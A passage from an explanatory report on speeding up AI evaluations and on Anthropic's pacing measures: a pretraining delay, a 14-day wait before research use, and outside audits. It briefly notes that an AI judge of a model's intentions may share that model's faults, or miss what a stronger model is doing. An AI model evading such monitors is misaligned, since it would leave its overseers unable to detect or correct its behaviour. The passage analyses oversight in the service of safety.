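AI may also reduce the cost of finding out how long tasks take people. For the NanoGPT study, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for a 1% gain in speed. If AI estimates were as good on other projects, METR would not have to pay several people to spend a month on each long task. But agreement on one project is weak evidence, especially when METR has little confidence in the 16-hour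 figure.

Designing good evaluations is harder to automate. Newsroom America reports two seemingly conflicting results from METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

"Borderline" for the best models' progress and "not useful" for their work can both be accurate if a design can reach the bar without being good enough for METR to use. On that reading, AI is improving at the task but does not yet save METR any work on it.

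OpenAI's data on its own research shows similar unevenness. In October 2026, its agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them, and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. These tasks are not the same as evaluation, but the results suggest that AI will help with some steps of an evaluation long before others.

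The slow steps would then determine how long testing takes. Suppose a full evaluation takes two weeks of automated tests and analysis, then six weeks with volunteers. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls from eight weeks to a little over six. Evaluators would save more time by running the volunteer study less often, as OpenAI does with its slower studies.

Evaluators who use AI to judge a model's intentions also risk using a judge that shares the model's faults. An older model that people understand better might be safer, but it would be more likely to miss what a stronger model was doing.

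### Buying time

If testing cannot become much faster, developers could slow down, which people now call "pacing". According to *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the biggest question in the debate is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two such measures at Anthropic in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

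Anthropic is delaying the training of its latest AI model to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models harder to steal.

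Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a December 2026 response to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay.

Part of the reason is probably that so much other work continues. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. The delay also does not apply to other companies, so if one of them would have reached a dangerous capability first, delaying Anthropic would not change when that happened.

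The delay could still help evaluators more than those few days suggest. Six weeks is long enough to run automated tests, investigate the results and fix some of the problems before the company has a stronger model. If Anthropic has better monitoring when it starts the next training run, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. It will have achieved much less if the staff who moved to safety work find they need six months.

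The 14-day wait addresses a different gap, between the end of training and a model's first use in building its successor. Two weeks is enough for most automated tests and, if little goes wrong, for a time-horizon evaluation. It is shorter than the 25 days OpenAI took to reach a conclusion about Astra, and much too short for a study with volunteers. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough for all three stages of testing that the UK institute described in 2024.

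The main practical objection is that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has slowed down. As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has made enough progress to continue. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment, so the company has to judge which projects count as capabilities research. A better coding agent, for instance, could help with both capabilities research and the exempt work.

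Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The earlier disclosure also makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice than it seemed.

A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic accepted earlier that a pause would hold only if the other leading developers took part, according to Scientific American. Support for acting together has grown. In a joint statement that Clark reproduces, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They warn that capabilities could advance faster than people can understand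 or control them.

Companies that wanted to slow down together would need a common measure of progress. OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss, partly because it would allow different developers to follow the same limits. But a limit based on that measure would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025, which came from later stages of training. Any agreed measure could become outdated similarly, so companies would need a way to revise it without giving each company an excuse to ignore it.

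Amodei's essay also calls for laws requiring independent tests, and for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could check the start of a training run and what staff do with a model during a 14-day wait. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but doubts that tests and audits would have "any teeth" unless someone can act on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators this kind of access, but Mowshowitz says they have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.
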